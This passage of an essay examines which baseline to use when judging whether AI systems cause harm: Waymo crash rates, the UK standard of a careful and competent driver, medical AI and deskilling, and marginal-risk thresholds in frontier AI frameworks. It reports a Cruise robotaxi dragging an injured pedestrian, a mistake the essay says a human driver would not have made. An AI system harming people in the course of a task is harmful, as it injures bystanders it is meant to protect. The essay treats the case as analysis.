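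The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million miles of driverless travel. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. TechSpot gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

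Critics mostly object to the data. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that crash data are much harder to sort through for self-driving cars than for human drivers. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. According to Quartz, the data are also limited to urban roads that Waymo mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only three or four in 271 million miles of average driving.

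None of this makes it likely that Waymo's cars injure more people than average drivers on the same streets. Their advantage is large, and it remains without the main correction and in an independent analysis. But the benchmark estimates what would have happened if people had driven the same miles, not what would have happened without Waymo, when some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

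### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the collision, and that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

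A car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6. If Waymo's estimate is correct, the child was much better off than if an attentive human had been driving, so the counterfactual formula implies that replacing the human with the AI benefited the child.

However, this comparison begins when the child appears, when the car is already going 17 miles per hour. A careful human might have noticed the parked cars and slowed down before then. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school during drop-off.

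A rough calculation shows how much the initial speed matters. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, which reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. Over the same braking distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed below about 16 miles per hour. Waymo's hypothetical human driver brakes later and reduces the square by only 17² − 14² = 93, but would also have stopped in time from about 10 miles per hour.

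So the same collision can count as a benefit if the baseline is an attentive driver already going 17 mph, and as a harm if the baseline is a careful driver who had slowed to 10 mph. Waymo's figure is useful evidence about how quickly its car reacted, but we need other evidence to decide whether the car should have been going that fast.

### Average, competent or best?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". This resembles the standard that British law already uses to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

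Suppose average drivers injure 4 people per million miles, and careful and competent drivers injure 2. A car that injures 3 is safer than the average driver but fails the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Replacing all drivers with such cars would prevent a quarter of the injuries, which is a strong argument for allowing them. But a passenger who would otherwise have travelled with a careful and competent driver would face more risk, and so would pedestrians on that route.

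The average driver is a statistical norm, while the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver is closer to an entitlement. We owe other people careful driving even when bad driving is common, so the British standard is more suitable for deciding whether a car's behaviour is acceptable. The best driver seems too demanding as a baseline, since we don't usually think good drivers wrong people by falling short of the best. That baseline becomes more reasonable if a safer system is readily available and costs no more.

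The Act also requires the principles to be designed to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. This is a counterfactual baseline for the whole road system, and it can give a different result from the standard for individual cars. For example, cars that meet the standard could still increase total injuries if they lead many people to travel by car instead of by train.

The standard is not yet fully in operation. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in 2025. It aims to start a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus-like services in spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The principles have to settle whether a car must match a careful driver only in its overall record or also in each situation, because a car with an excellent record could still make a mistake that no careful person would make.

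### The person newly injured

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Lehner and Yeo say that a human driver would not have made this mistake. About a week earlier, a study had found that Cruise's taxis caused 94% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers.

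California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Lehner and Yeo present this as a case where one bad outcome outweighed a large overall benefit. That explains only part of it, because the state regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, after a dispute over whether Cruise had shown the regulator the video of the dragging.

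The same issue applies to Waymo's figures on a larger scale. A net reduction of 841 crashes doesn't mean that all 185 actual crashes would have happened anyway, because crashes depend on exactly where cars are at a particular second, and human drivers would have been in slightly different places. Nearly all the people injured in the 185 crashes would probably have escaped injury that day if humans had been driving, while others, whom we can't identify, would have been hurt instead.

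The overall reduction is a good argument against banning the cars. It is also a partial answer to an injured person, since everyone on those streets, including that person, faced a lower risk beforehand. But lowering someone's risk doesn't pay their medical bills. We wouldn't let a surgeon who saves many lives ignore a patient injured by a careless mistake.

British law separates permission to use self-driving cars from compensation for their victims. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally has to pay the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, or that a careful human would have avoided the crash. This seems sensible, because the public can keep the benefit of fewer injuries while the people who are still hurt get compensation.

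### When the human baseline fades

Human performance also changes as people come to depend on AI. Suppose that after ten years our doctor would correctly diagnose only 70 of 100 patients when working alone, but still diagnoses 88 correctly with AI. The apparent benefit of the AI has risen from 8 patients to 18, although patients are no better off. The number of spoiled cases may also fall. If the doctor has lost the skill to find a certain kind of tumour, the AI no longer counts as harming a patient when it misses one.

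There is some evidence of this kind of decline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the fall.

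Cutting staff has a more extreme effect. Once a hospital has dismissed all its radiologists, nobody would read the scans if the AI didn't. Any tumour the AI misses would also have gone unnoticed without it, so by the counterfactual formula the AI harms nobody, however many tumours it misses.

One solution is to fix the baseline at the time the hospital adopted AI. Zhang and colleagues do something similar because repeating a randomised trial for every new model is rarely feasible. They use data from earlier trials, including the patients whose doctors had no AI, to estimate a range for the new model's effect. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. Training and equipment might have improved without AI, and the doctors in an old trial may not resemble those who now use the system.

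Comparing each new AI system with the one before it is worse than comparing it with human performance. *Counterfactual Harm*, the critique that favours "interventionist harm", uses three tuberculosis treatments to show that pairwise comparisons of harm can form a cycle. The same can happen when a hospital replaces a doctor with one AI system and then with another.

| Patients | Doctor alone | First system | Second system |
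|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Poor result | Fair result | Good result |
| Group 2 | Fair result | Good result | Poor result |
| Group 3 | Good result | Poor result | Fair result |

Replacing the doctor with the first system leaves only group 3 worse off, and replacing that system with the second leaves only group 2 worse off. Each change harms a third of the patients and benefits the rest. But the second system leaves groups 2 and 3, two-thirds of all patients, worse off than the doctor did. A hospital that checks each update only against the previous version won't notice this.

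An entitlement baseline avoids some of these problems. If patients are owed the care of a competent doctor, a hospital can't lower the standard by dismissing its doctors or letting their skills decline. But someone still has to decide what competence means when few doctors work without AI. The standard may eventually include the use of AI. The family in the tumour dispute could then make the opposite complaint, that a hospital harmed a patient by relying on a doctor when an AI would have found the tumour.

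### Marginal risk

AI companies use a related baseline when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to the risk from what people could already do without it, for example with textbooks and search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can easily find, its marginal risk is small even if the instructions are dangerous.

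This baseline can also rise as new models are released. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools, and each of ten new models adds one percentage point. No model adds much to what was available just before its release, but together they double the attacker's chance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

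The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The exception is reasonable if the rival's model has already made the danger unavoidable, but it has the usual problem with preemption, since each company can cite the other's model to excuse its own. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would uniquely enable the catastrophe, just as neither of Feit's two shooters makes a difference to whether the victim dies.
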